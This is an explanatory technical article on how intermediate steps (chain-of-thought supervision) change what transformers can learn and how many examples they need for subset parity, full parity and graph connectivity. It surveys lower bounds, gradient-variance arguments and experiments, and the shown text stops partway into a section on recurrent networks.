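# Chain-of-thought and sample efficiency: how intermediate steps help transformers learn parity, graph connectivity and multi-step inference

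## What is compared when a model learns with and without intermediate steps?

A chain of thought (CoT), or scratchpad, is a sequence of intermediate tokens that a language model produces between a question and its final answer. A person adding 29 and 57 on paper writes down a 6, carries a 1, and then writes the 8. A model with a scratchpad writes similar steps as text. Training a model on examples that include such steps (CoT supervision) can take far fewer examples or updates than training it on only questions and final answers (end-to-end learning). For some tasks, the number required is provably polynomial with CoT supervision and exponential with end-to-end learning.

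The gap between learning with and without intermediate steps is clearest on two tasks that look almost trivial: deciding whether a few chosen bits sum to an odd number, and deciding whether two points in a network are connected. The gap on the first task is more puzzling, because a small transformer can compute the answer without intermediate steps, yet training on answers alone mostly fails to produce one that does.

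### How a transformer produces and learns tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. In the experiments below, they are mostly single bits or the names of points in a graph. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program uses those probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

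Nearly all current language models are transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give a compact account of the parts. Every token first becomes a vector, the sum of one vector for what the token is and one for where it stands. A layer then updates all the vectors in two moves. The first is attention, the only place where information passes between positions. Learned matrices turn the vector at each position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Position $i$ then takes in a weighted average of the values, in which position $j$ has the weight

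$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In a model that generates text, the sum runs only over position $i$ and the positions before it. One such set of matrices is a head, and a layer usually runs several heads side by side. The second move is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

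A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately has the same few rounds of attention for a question of ten tokens as for one of ten thousand. Each intermediate token adds another pass through all the layers, and later passes can attend to the tokens that earlier passes produced.

Gradient descent sets the weights, which are the numbers in the model's matrices. A training program takes a batch of examples and computes a loss that is high when the model gives the correct next tokens low probability. It then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, and repeats. This procedure follows only the local slope of the loss and does not test candidate rules against the data, which causes most of the difficulty with parity.

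When the examples contain steps, training normally uses teacher forcing, in which the model gets the correct earlier steps as input while it learns each later one. At test time it has only the steps it wrote itself, so an early error can make all the later steps wrong. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) shows that the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the individual steps' error rates under teacher forcing. For example, if three steps each go wrong 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 3% of the time.

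### Parity and connectivity

In subset parity, or $k$-parity, the question is whether the sum of $k$ particular bits, out of $n$ input bits, is odd. The choice of bits stays the same throughout training and testing, but nobody tells the learner which they are. With $S$ for the set of secret positions, the function is

$$f(b) = \Big(\sum_{i \in S} b_i\Big) \bmod 2,$$

the remainder that the sum leaves on division by 2. Combining the secret bits one at a time with exclusive or gives the same result. Exclusive or, written $\oplus$, is 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 otherwise.

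Some papers write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$ and the parity as their product, which amounts to the same thing.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, use a five-bit example in which the secret bits are the first, second and fourth. Take the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The secret bits are 0, 1 and 1, their sum is 2, and the answer is 0. The training sequence has one of two forms:

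| Format | Input | End-of-input marker | Steps | Answer | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steps | 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 7 tokens |
| With steps | 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 1 | 0 | 9 tokens |

The steps and the answer are the running parities 0, 1, 0. The first is the first secret bit, the second is $0 \oplus 1 = 1$, and the third, which is also the answer, is $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. In general, the sequence without steps has $n+2$ tokens and the sequence with steps has $n+k+1$. The secret bits can be added to the running parity in any order, as long as the order is the same in every example.

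The two extra tokens change what the model can learn from. Without steps, the loss covers a single token that depends on three input bits. With steps, it covers three tokens, each of which depends only on the token before it and one input bit. A person comparing a handful of these sequences would soon notice that the first step always matches the first input bit and no other. Without steps, no single bit helps predict the answer, because over random inputs the answer agrees with each bit exactly half the time.

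A written step carries information about the function and may also help the model compute it. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) separates the first benefit, which is statistical, from the second, which is representational. It also points out a mismatch between training, which rewards correct steps and answers together, and testing, which counts only the answer.

Full parity depends on all $n$ input bits, so there is only one function for each input length and no secret subset. Results about subset parity do not automatically apply to it. For example, according to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), the paper's own learning bound covers full parity, while an earlier theorem by Kim and Suzuki on the benefit of chain of thought covers subset parity.

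The other standard task is graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the usual definition of the task, which is to decide whether a path of edges connects two given vertices, $s$ and $t$. The input is a list of edges followed by the two vertices, and the answer is yes or no. Multi-step inference can be posed as the same kind of task. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) treats "$a$ implies $b$" as an edge from $a$ to $b$, so one statement follows from another if a path leads to it from the other. The choice of graphs matters because in many random graphs a model can score well just by checking how many edges the two vertices have. Abbe and colleagues built the cycle task, a choice between one long cycle and two short ones, to remove such shortcuts.

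### What a transformer can compute and what training finds

Expressivity is whether some setting of the weights computes a function. Learnability is whether training finds such a setting. Steps can help with both.

On the expressivity side the theory is well developed. Earlier proofs had confined transformers that answer at once to a class called $TC^0$: the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates may take majority votes. Connectivity in directed graphs lies outside $TC^0$ if standard conjectures hold. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length adds little to this. For a slightly idealised transformer, a linear number is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, and a polynomial number gives exactly the problems that a computer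 can solve in polynomial time. None of this can explain a gap on a function that the transformer already computes in one pass, and parity is such a function. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can represent $k$-parity without steps, for $k$ somewhat below $n$. (The numerical precision matters here. Their construction uses a number of bits that grows with $\log n$. With constant precision, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, fixed-depth transformers drop into a smaller class, $AC^0$, and parity is the textbook example of a function outside it.)

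In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained only on the final answer reached 66% accuracy on 8-bit parity and 50%, which is chance, on anything longer. Other models, which also answered without a chain but had running targets during training, solved parity in 15 of 18 runs. Weights that compute parity in one pass therefore exist, and gradient descent can reach them, but it did not do so when trained on final answers alone.

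More data does not obviously help. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on full parity with up to 65,536 examples. At 8 bits and the largest training set, training accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% across five runs, even though only 256 different 8-bit strings exist and a lookup table could have stored every answer. Because the models could not fit even their training data, a shortage of examples does not explain the failure, which the researchers attribute to optimization. The same architecture could learn the parity of a small hidden subset of the bits, but at each length of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded.

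The same transformers failed on connectivity even with graphs of 8 vertices, but the expressivity theories had predicted trouble there too, so the failure alone doesn't settle which explanation is right. An asymptotic limit probably has little bearing on graphs this small. Abbe and colleagues add that a transformer whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input can express connectivity, and they treat the problem as one of learnability throughout. A simpler task from the 2026 experiments also suggests that the difficulty lies in learning. The small transformers had to say whether a particular edge appeared in a list. They failed when they learned from the final answer alone and succeeded when training gave them a target for every edge.

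### Six things that "efficiency" can mean

Papers on this subject claim savings in several different currencies.

| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Distinct examples | Different examples in the training set |
| Fresh examples seen | Examples drawn during a run that generates new ones for every update |
| Passes over the data | How often training goes through the same set |
| Gradient queries | Gradients that the training algorithm asks for, each accurate to within a stated error |
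| Parameters | Weights in the model |
| Tokens at inference | Tokens that the trained model generates for each answer |

Strictly, sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. It can be small for an ideal learner, which can compare every candidate function with the data. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of about $k \log n$ for subset parity. With $k=6$ relevant bits out of $n=20$, there are 38,760 possible subsets. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so after 25 examples the chance that any wrong subset fits them all is about one in a thousand.

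Wen and colleagues trained transformers on that same problem with 10,000 examples. Without intermediate steps, most of the architectures they tried reached perfect accuracy when given up to 1,000 passes over the data. With steps, 5 passes were enough. In this experiment, steps reduced the number of passes by a factor of up to 200 but showed no reduction in the number of distinct examples, because 10,000 sufficed either way.

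In their main experiments, the same researchers drew fresh examples for every update and counted how many the model had trained on when it first reached perfect validation accuracy. This measure is valid, but it ties data to computation because a run that needs ten times as many updates also uses ten times as many examples. A high count alone could therefore mean either that the data contain little information or that gradient descent is slow to use it.

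Training repeatedly on a small set of examples can even work better than training on a larger set. Without intermediate steps, a four-layer transformer learned the 20-bit problem from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with 1,000,000. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found a similar effect on greatest common divisors, modular multiplication and matrix eigenvalues. For a fixed number of updates, models trained on smaller, repeated sets did better than models trained on larger sets used only once. The 2026 parity experiments with up to 65,536 examples also fixed the number of updates, so their smaller training sets got more passes. A plot of accuracy against training-set size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the number of passes changed with size.

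Gradient queries are used mainly in theory. In these theorems, the algorithm requests the gradient of the average loss and receives it with some error $\tau$, and the number of requests is counted. Averaging over roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples gives that accuracy, so converting queries into examples requires assumptions about $\tau$ and about whether examples are reused. Wen and colleagues distinguish their own theorem, which counts examples, from Kim and Suzuki's, which counts gradient steps.

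Training resources can partly substitute for one another. For subset parity without steps, Edelman and colleagues prove a lower bound on the product of the number of parameters, the number of updates and $1/\tau^2$. The bound is lower if a smaller chance of success is acceptable. Unless the product exceeds about half the number of possible subsets, training can fail to learn anything about the correct one. A wider network can therefore substitute for a larger dataset, and a paper that reports fewer examples may have needed more parameters.

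An example with steps contains more tokens than one without. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a small model learned three-digit addition perfectly from 1,000 examples with detailed steps or 2,000 with brief ones, while the best format without steps took more than 4,000. The paper notes that the format needing the fewest examples may not need the fewest tokens. The model must also generate the extra tokens every time it answers, unless further training lets it do without them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that this is possible for a simplified one-layer transformer, which learns subset parity with written steps and then learns to answer in a single step as the written steps are gradually removed during training. Removing the steps abruptly can make the model fail. In *Ceiling of a Task*, parity models that had learned with a chain fell from perfect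 accuracy to chance when the experimenters erased it at test time.

Even papers that count the same quantity may stop counting at different levels of accuracy. Wen and colleagues wait for 100% validation accuracy. Wies and colleagues consider parity learned at 60%, noting that accuracy jumped above 95% soon afterwards. In their 2026 tests, Altabaa and colleagues require 90% on a scale where guessing scores zero, but only one of five runs has to reach it.

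### From scratchpads to the first learnability theorem

Teaching through intermediate goals is much older than language models. Wies and colleagues trace it to B. F. Skinner's work on training animals. They also cite Gülçehre and Bengio, who argued in 2016 that neural networks need supervision on intermediate steps to avoid bad local minima.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the scratchpad in *Show Your Work* because a transformer otherwise had to do a whole calculation in one forward pass, with the same amount of computation for hard questions as for easy ones. They left the architecture unchanged and wrote the steps of long addition into the training text. They trained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could add, while those without one could not, even at the largest size. On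 sums of nine and ten digits, the scratchpad models kept improving with scale and the others failed completely. But when a very large model learned to predict the output of real Python programs from only 374 training tasks, it got 10% right by answering directly and 5% by writing out the execution first.

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt of a trained model, which then wrote out its own steps. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so better answers from prompting are not in themselves evidence of how far intermediate steps can reduce the number of training examples a model needs.

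Wies and colleagues gave the first proof that intermediate supervision can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable for a neural network. The task was to compute the parity of a secret subset containing half of the input bits, and the steps were parities of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, up to the answer. With these steps, a simple recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) learns the task with a polynomial number of examples and updates. They extended the result to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, provided the training data include enough of the computation. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, but they also ran the experiment on a transformer the size of BERT, an early Google language model. It learned the 32-bit problem easily with steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates.

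The other half of their theorem, that learning parity without intermediate steps takes exponentially many updates, relies on older results about gradient descent. This half applies to full gradient descent, which averages over all the data at every update. They note that it does not extend to stochastic gradient descent from specially constructed starting weights.

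## Why is parity hard to learn from answers alone?

The older results about gradient descent rest on one property of parity. Suppose that every input bit is an independent fair coin flip, and write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$, so that the parity of a subset $S$ is the product $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. Now multiply it by the parity of some other subset $S'$. Any bit in both subsets appears twice and cancels, because its square is 1. What remains is the product of the bits that lie in exactly one of the two subsets. If the subsets differ, at least one bit remains, and a product of independent fair bits averages zero:

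$$\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)\big] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S = S' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if their subsets differ by a single bit. Functions with this property are called orthogonal. If the secret bits are the first, second and fourth, a guess of first, second and fifth scores 50%, and so does a guess with no correct positions. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner's accuracy therefore gives no feedback about which of its guessed positions are right, or how many.

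Looking at some of the secret bits doesn't help either. Given the values of any $k-1$ of them, the last one is still a fair coin flip, and it alone decides the answer. So no proper subset of the secret bits carries any information about the answer. (The globality barrier extends this observation to tasks other than parity.)

### How little the gradient depends on the secret bits

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what orthogonality means for training. They asked how much the gradient would change if the secret subset were a different one. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of candidate targets, $h$ the true one, and $p_w(x)$ the output of a model with weights $w$. With the squared loss $L_h(w) = \frac12 \mathbb{E}[(p_w(x) - h(x))^2]$, the gradient is

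$$\nabla L_h(w) = \mathbb{E}[p_w(x)\,g(x)] - \mathbb{E}[h(x)\,g(x)], \qquad g(x) = \nabla_w\, p_w(x).$$

The first term is the same for every target, so only the second term contains information about $h$. It measures how strongly the target correlates with the derivatives of the model's output.

Take a single weight, number $j$. Its derivative $g_j$ is some function of the input. The squared correlations of any function with a set of orthogonal parities add up to at most the function's own mean square. (This is Bessel's inequality, a relative of Pythagoras's theorem: the squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length.) Averaged over all the candidates, the squared correlation is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]/|\mathcal{H}|$. Adding up over all the weights gives

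$$\mathrm{Var}_{h}\big[\nabla L_h(w)\big] \le \frac{F(w)^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}, \qquad F(w)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)\|^2.$$

A similar argument applies to common classification losses. The bound depends on the architecture only through $F$, so a deeper or wider network is still limited by it unless its derivatives are enormous.

With $n = 30$ input bits and $k = 4$ secret ones, there are 27,405 candidates, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most $F/\sqrt{27{,}405}$, or 0.6% of $F$, which is small but measurable. With $n = 64$ and $k = 32$, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ candidates, and the same part shrinks to less than a billionth of $F$, about 80 times smaller than the relative rounding error of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

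Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also ran the experiment, using a secret subset of random size and a network with one hidden layer wide enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a given number of updates fell as the input got longer. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing in a reasonable time.

The bound is an average over targets at fixed weights, so the gradient can still be strong near weights that already compute something close to the right parity. Those weights are hard to reach because almost everywhere else the gradient is nearly the same whatever the secret bits are.

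### Statistical queries and the cost of about $n^k$

The statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, turns this observation into a lower bound on work. The learner chooses a function $q(x, y)$ of the input and the answer, with values between $-1$ and $1$, and receives the average of $q$ over the data to within a tolerance $\tau$, but never sees individual examples. Gradient descent fits this model because each component of a gradient is such an average.

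Bessel's inequality again limits what a query can achieve. For all but about $1/\tau^2$ of the candidate parities, the true average lies within $\tau$ of a default value that has nothing to do with the target. An oracle can return this default, and the learner then finds out only that the target is not among those $1/\tau^2$ exceptions. After $T$ queries it has eliminated at most about $T/\tau^2$ candidates, so it needs

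$$\frac{T}{\tau^2} \gtrsim \binom{n}{k},$$

and for a fixed $k$ the right-hand side grows like $n^k$.

For 4 secret bits out of 30, a tolerance $\tau$ of 0.1 means that each query eliminates at most 100 candidate subsets, so the learner needs about 274 queries. With a tolerance of 0.01, three might be enough. But each query takes about $1/\tau^2$ fresh examples, so the learner uses about 27,000 to 30,000 examples in either case, roughly one for every candidate subset. An ideal learner would need about 25. The trade-off that Edelman and colleagues proved between parameters, updates and gradient accuracy is the same count applied to a network, where each weight's derivative is one query.

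### Networks that come close to the limit

A lower bound doesn't establish whether real networks come close to it, but in 2022 Barak and colleagues showed that they do on small problems. They trained 15 kinds of network to compute the parity of 2, 3 or 4 secret bits in inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, drawing fresh examples for every update. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every problem within 100,000 updates in at least a fifth of the runs. A simplified transformer also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 examples or more. The number of updates grew roughly like $n^{\alpha k}$ for a small constant $\alpha$, although the growth became steeper on longer inputs.

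In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose sharply. Training was probably not a blind search, although the sudden rise makes it look like one, because a blind search would sometimes succeed early and none of a million short runs did.

Their explanation is easiest to follow for a single neuron with every weight set to 1, whose output is the sum of the bits if that is positive and zero otherwise. If training rewards correlation with the answer, the gradient for weight $i$ is, up to sign, the average of

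$$\chi_S(x) \cdot x_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\Big[\textstyle\sum_j x_j \ge 0\Big].$$

Multiplying the parity by $x_i$ leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits if bit $i$ is secret, because the bit cancels, and a parity of $k+1$ bits otherwise. The last factor indicates whether at least half of the bits are $+1$, and for even $k$ it correlates slightly more with parities of $k-1$ bits than with parities of $k+1$. The gradient is therefore slightly larger at the secret positions. The difference is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so about $n^{k-1}$ examples are enough to detect it. In larger networks, training can amplify this difference for a long time before accuracy improves.

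They proved a weaker result for a standard network than they observed, and later work narrowed the gap. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compares the main results, including one by Suzuki and colleagues from 2023 that uses very few examples but an exponentially wide network. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the target accuracy, and $s$ is the number of input bits each neuron is connected to at the start.

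| Result | Network width | Examples | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | $2^{\Theta(k)}$ | $n^{k+1}$ | $n$ |
| Edelman and colleagues | $(n/s)^k$ | $(s/k)^{k-1}\, n^2$ | constant |
| Suzuki and colleagues | $e^n$ | $n$ | $e^n$ |
| Kou and colleagues | $2^{\Theta(k)}$ | $n^{k-1}$ | $\log n$ |

For 4 secret bits out of 30, going from $n^{k+1}$ to $n^{k-1}$ reduces the number of examples from 24 million to 27,000, ignoring constants. Each example gives $n$ derivatives per neuron, so $n^{k-1}$ examples amount to about $n^k$ queries, which is the limit. Kou and colleagues reach this limit with an algorithm that uses only the sign of each derivative and ignores very small derivatives. But their network is tailored to the task. Its neurons raise their input to the power $k$, so its designer has to know how many secret bits there are.

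For any fixed $k$, the resources required near the limit are all polynomial in $n$. They can be exponential only when $k$ grows with $n$, and the exponential requirements reported in papers are usually exponential in $k$.

### What Gaussian elimination does differently

None of this makes noiseless parity a hard problem. Write the bits as 0 and 1 again, and let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ is secret and 0 if not. Every example is then a linear equation,

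$$s_1 b_1 + s_2 b_2 + \dots + s_n b_n = y \pmod 2,$$

and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves for the $s_i$. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, put its cost at a number of examples proportional to $n$ and about $n^3$ steps. For 64 bits, 74 random examples pin down every $s_i$ with a probability of about 99.9%, and the calculation takes on the order of 260,000 elementary operations. It makes no difference whether the secret subset has 4 bits or 32.

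Gaussian elimination adds examples together so that unknowns cancel. Gradient descent runs the model on each example separately and averages the resulting gradients, which obscures the individual equations that elimination would combine. The examples contain enough information to learn parity, but extracting it by gradient descent is computationally hard.

If a small share of the training answers are flipped, every addition compounds the errors, and after many additions the sums are little better than coin flips. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that every algorithm for noisy sparse parity needs about $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this conjecture. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained still learned when some answers were flipped at random, so gradient training is a more reasonable way to learn parity than the noiseless case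 suggests.

The variance bound also does not prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail. It applies to the gradient averaged over all inputs, whereas stochastic training uses gradients from a few examples at a time, which contain much more information. In a fully connected first layer, for instance, the gradient on one example is proportional to the example. Abbe and Sandon point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. They also constructed a network that learns parity in polynomial time under stochastic gradient descent. Its architecture is very specific, so its success is little evidence of whether a standard transformer would learn the same method.

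### Two lower bounds for training without steps

A proof that transformers cannot learn parity from answers alone therefore has to restrict the training in some way. The literature on chain of thought includes two such proofs, one limiting the accuracy of the gradients and the other limiting memory.

Kim and Suzuki consider $N$ training examples and a number of secret bits proportional to $n$. The learner may be any algorithm that requests gradients of the average loss on those examples. An adversary can add an error of at most $\varepsilon$ to each gradient. Its best strategy is to return the gradient's average over all possible targets whenever that average is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gradient. This reply is the same whatever the secret bits are, and the variance bound ensures that the learner receives it for nearly every target.

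The theorem shows that if $N$ is exponential in $n$, every algorithm that uses polynomially many gradients fails, even when $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small. The algorithm's expected squared error stays within an exponentially small distance of 1, the error of a model that always outputs zero. If $N$ is only polynomial in $n$, the guarantees are polynomial too.

The bound weakens as the sample shrinks, because different parities are exactly orthogonal only when averaged over all inputs. On a sample of $N$ inputs, two different parities typically have a chance correlation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With a million examples that is 0.001, far more than the roughly $10^{-18}$ in the variance bound for 64 bits. The proof doesn't rule out that a learner could exploit these chance correlations. The weaker bound is a limit of the proof technique, and doesn't mean that small samples make parity easy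 for real networks.

The polynomial part of the paper's result is easy to overstate. With about $n^{12}$ examples, and gradients of the size and accuracy in the paper's transformer model, it shows that the learner needs more than about $n^{1/4}$ gradients. For 64 bits, ignoring constants, that gives a lower bound of about three gradients with nearly $5 \times 10^{21}$ examples, which is more than the number of different inputs. The result is asymptotic, so these figures aren't predictions for 64 bits, and it doesn't give an exponential lower bound for datasets of realistic size.

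The hardness result also depends on an adversary choosing the gradient errors to hide the target. Rounding and sampling cause errors in real training, but nothing selects them for that purpose. Kim and Suzuki correct the corresponding theorem of Wies and colleagues, which was worded to cover any gradient error of the stated size, although its proof works only for certain adversarial errors.

The paper's experiment is in some ways more persuasive than its theorem, because the experiment had no adversary. In it, a one-layer transformer trained on 100,000 examples with 32 secret bits out of 64. The model could apply itself repeatedly before answering, but the loss depended only on the final answer. The model stopped improving almost at once, with outputs close to zero, and a multilayer transformer did no better. A model in the same paper that was trained with supervision on the intermediate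 steps learned the task.

Wen and colleagues instead limit memory, without assuming that an adversary tampers with the gradients. Their theorem concerns a simplified transformer with a constant number of layers and a parameter count that grows more slowly than $nk/\log n$. The model trains by stochastic gradient descent, makes a constant number of passes over the data, and has only enough memory to store its weights at $\log n$ bits each. Under these conditions, it needs $2^{\Omega(k)}$ examples to reach any accuracy above 50% with probability above one half.

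Gaussian elimination has to store about $n$ equations of $n$ bits each. Results from the theory of online learning show that a learner with fewer than about $nk$ bits of memory needs exponentially many examples, because it cannot retain enough information about past examples to combine them with new ones. This memory limit makes parity hard to learn even though a model this small can still represent the answer.

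Practical models have far more memory than the theorem assumes. For 64 input bits, 32 of them secret, $nk$ is 2,048, while a single $64 \times 64$ attention matrix holds 4,096 weights. The theorem shows that some transformers large enough to compute parity are too small to learn it efficiently, but it leaves open what happens in transformers with more memory.

Neither theorem covers the usual procedure of training a model with plenty of parameters on mini-batches, with many passes over the same data. Earlier work had proved exponential lower bounds for stochastic gradient descent with added noise or with a cap on how many weights change per update. Wen and colleagues say the question remains unclear for standard mini-batch training. Their successful runs without intermediate steps used repeated data, so neither theorem applies to them. The statistical query count of about $n^k$ is probably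 still the best guide to how hard parity will be to learn with ordinary training, but it is only a rule of thumb in that setting.

### Why full parity is a separate problem

The arguments so far depend on the learner not knowing which bits matter. Full parity uses every bit, so there is only one candidate function, $|\mathcal{H}| = 1$, and the variance bound is trivial. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can solve the task. Transformers still struggle with it, so the cause must lie in the architecture.

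Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a yes/no function is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. It is $n$ for full parity, because every flip changes the answer, and $k$ for $k$-parity. For majority, which asks whether most of the bits are 1, it grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, because a single flip changes the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

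Attention takes weighted averages, and in an average over $n$ positions, one bit typically moves the result by about $1/n$. To compute full parity, a transformer has to turn that shift into a reversal of its output. Very large weights can do this. Layer normalization can too, because it divides each vector by its standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when that deviation is close to zero. Hahn and Rofin prove that for full parity, the weights or the magnification must keep growing as the input gets longer.

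Such magnification is fragile, since a slight change in the weights alters the small number by which the network divides. Their main theorem makes this precise. Let $T_\theta$ be a transformer with weights $\theta$ whose output is always $+1$ or $-1$, with $\ell$ layers and a width $d$ greater than $12\ell$. Shift the weights by a vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ in a random direction. Then

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\; \liminf_{n \to \infty}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n} \;-\; \ell\, e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

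For full parity, the right-hand side is close to 1, the squared error of a model that always outputs zero. So on long enough inputs, an arbitrarily small change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity typically destroys its accuracy. Weights that compute parity lie in sharp, isolated minima of the loss, which training is unlikely to find. For $k$-parity with fixed $k$, sensitivity divided by $n$ goes to zero, so the theorem does not predict this difficulty.

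Hahn and Rofin note that their result is asymptotic, covers encoders (transformers in which every position can attend to every other) but not the left-to-right models that generate text, and describes the shape of the loss rather than the path training takes through it. In their experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but for majority and two simpler functions it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. On 25-bit parity, the loss fell suddenly at the same moment sharpness jumped.

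They discarded the runs that did not converge, so these measurements describe the solutions that training found, not how often it found one. But some of their transformers, which were encoders with learned position vectors, did learn full parity at 25 bits. Those of Altabaa and colleagues, which were left-to-right models with a different position scheme, could not fit it at 8. An asymptotic theorem can hardly explain a failure at 8 bits, and the contrast suggests that details of the set-up matter a good deal at these lengths.

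Altabaa and colleagues suspect that, of the seven theories they compared, sensitivity comes closest to the true mechanism because it is the only one that concerns learning. It correctly predicted the outcome on six of the nine tasks it applies to. On the other three, it did not predict difficulty, but the transformers failed to learn the task. One of these tasks required the model to look up two or three listed positions and report the parity of the bits there. High sensitivity may be a good sign that a task will be hard to learn, but transformers can also fail to learn tasks with low sensitivity.

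When the secret subset contains a fixed fraction of the input, as in the theorems of Wies and colleagues and of Kim and Suzuki, the number of candidate subsets grows exponentially with $n$, and the sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$. Written steps remove the sensitivity problem, because each running parity, given the one before it, has constant sensitivity regardless of input length.

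## How do intermediate steps make parity learnable?

Written steps make each prediction less sensitive and also create correlations that gradient descent can detect. In the five-bit example with the first, second and fourth bits secret, the second running parity is $b_1 \oplus b_2$. The table shows how often this parity agrees with each input bit over all 32 possible inputs, split by the value of the first running parity.

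| Input bit | First running parity is 0 | First running parity is 1 | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 16 of 32 |
| Second | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 32 |
| Third | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 16 of 32 |
| Fourth | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 16 of 32 |
| Fifth | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 16 of 32 |

Over all inputs, each bit matches the value of the next step half the time. Among inputs with the same running parity, the second bit always matches it if the running parity is 0 and never matches it if the running parity is 1, while every other bit still matches half the time. The same is true of the fourth bit at the third step.

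With bits written as $+1$ and $-1$, let $r_t$ be the running parity after $t$ steps and $s_t$ the position of the bit that enters at step $t$. Then $r_t = r_{t-1}\,x_{s_t}$, and so for any input bit $j$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_t\, r_{t-1}\, x_j\big] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = s_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With intermediate steps, a learner can look for each secret bit separately. If 32 of 64 bits are secret, it chooses among 64 candidates at each of 32 steps, instead of among $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ subsets at once. Teacher forcing supplies the correct running parity, and each step has its own term in the loss, so a right guess at one step lowers the loss even when the guess at another is wrong.

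The network still has to combine two tokens non-additively, because after the first step each new running parity is uncorrelated with the previous parity alone and with the incoming bit alone. The theorems below differ in how the network gets this ability.

The correct steps themselves help, not merely the extra room for computation. *Ceiling of a Task* compares models trained on real steps with models that had a fixed filler token in place of every step. The filler-token models did no better than models that answered immediately, whereas the models trained on real steps reached 100% accuracy at every length from 8 to 256 bits.

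### Recurrent networks and the linearised proof

Wies and colleagues arrange the steps as a binary tree. With 8 input bits, 4 of them secret, the first two steps are each the parity of a different pair of secret bits, and the answer is the parity of those two results. With $n$ input bits, $n/2$ of them secret, there are $n/2 - 1$ steps, including the answer, and each step depends on exactly two earlier tokens.

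Their recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a hidden state $h_t$, which it updates by

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + A e_{z_t}),$$

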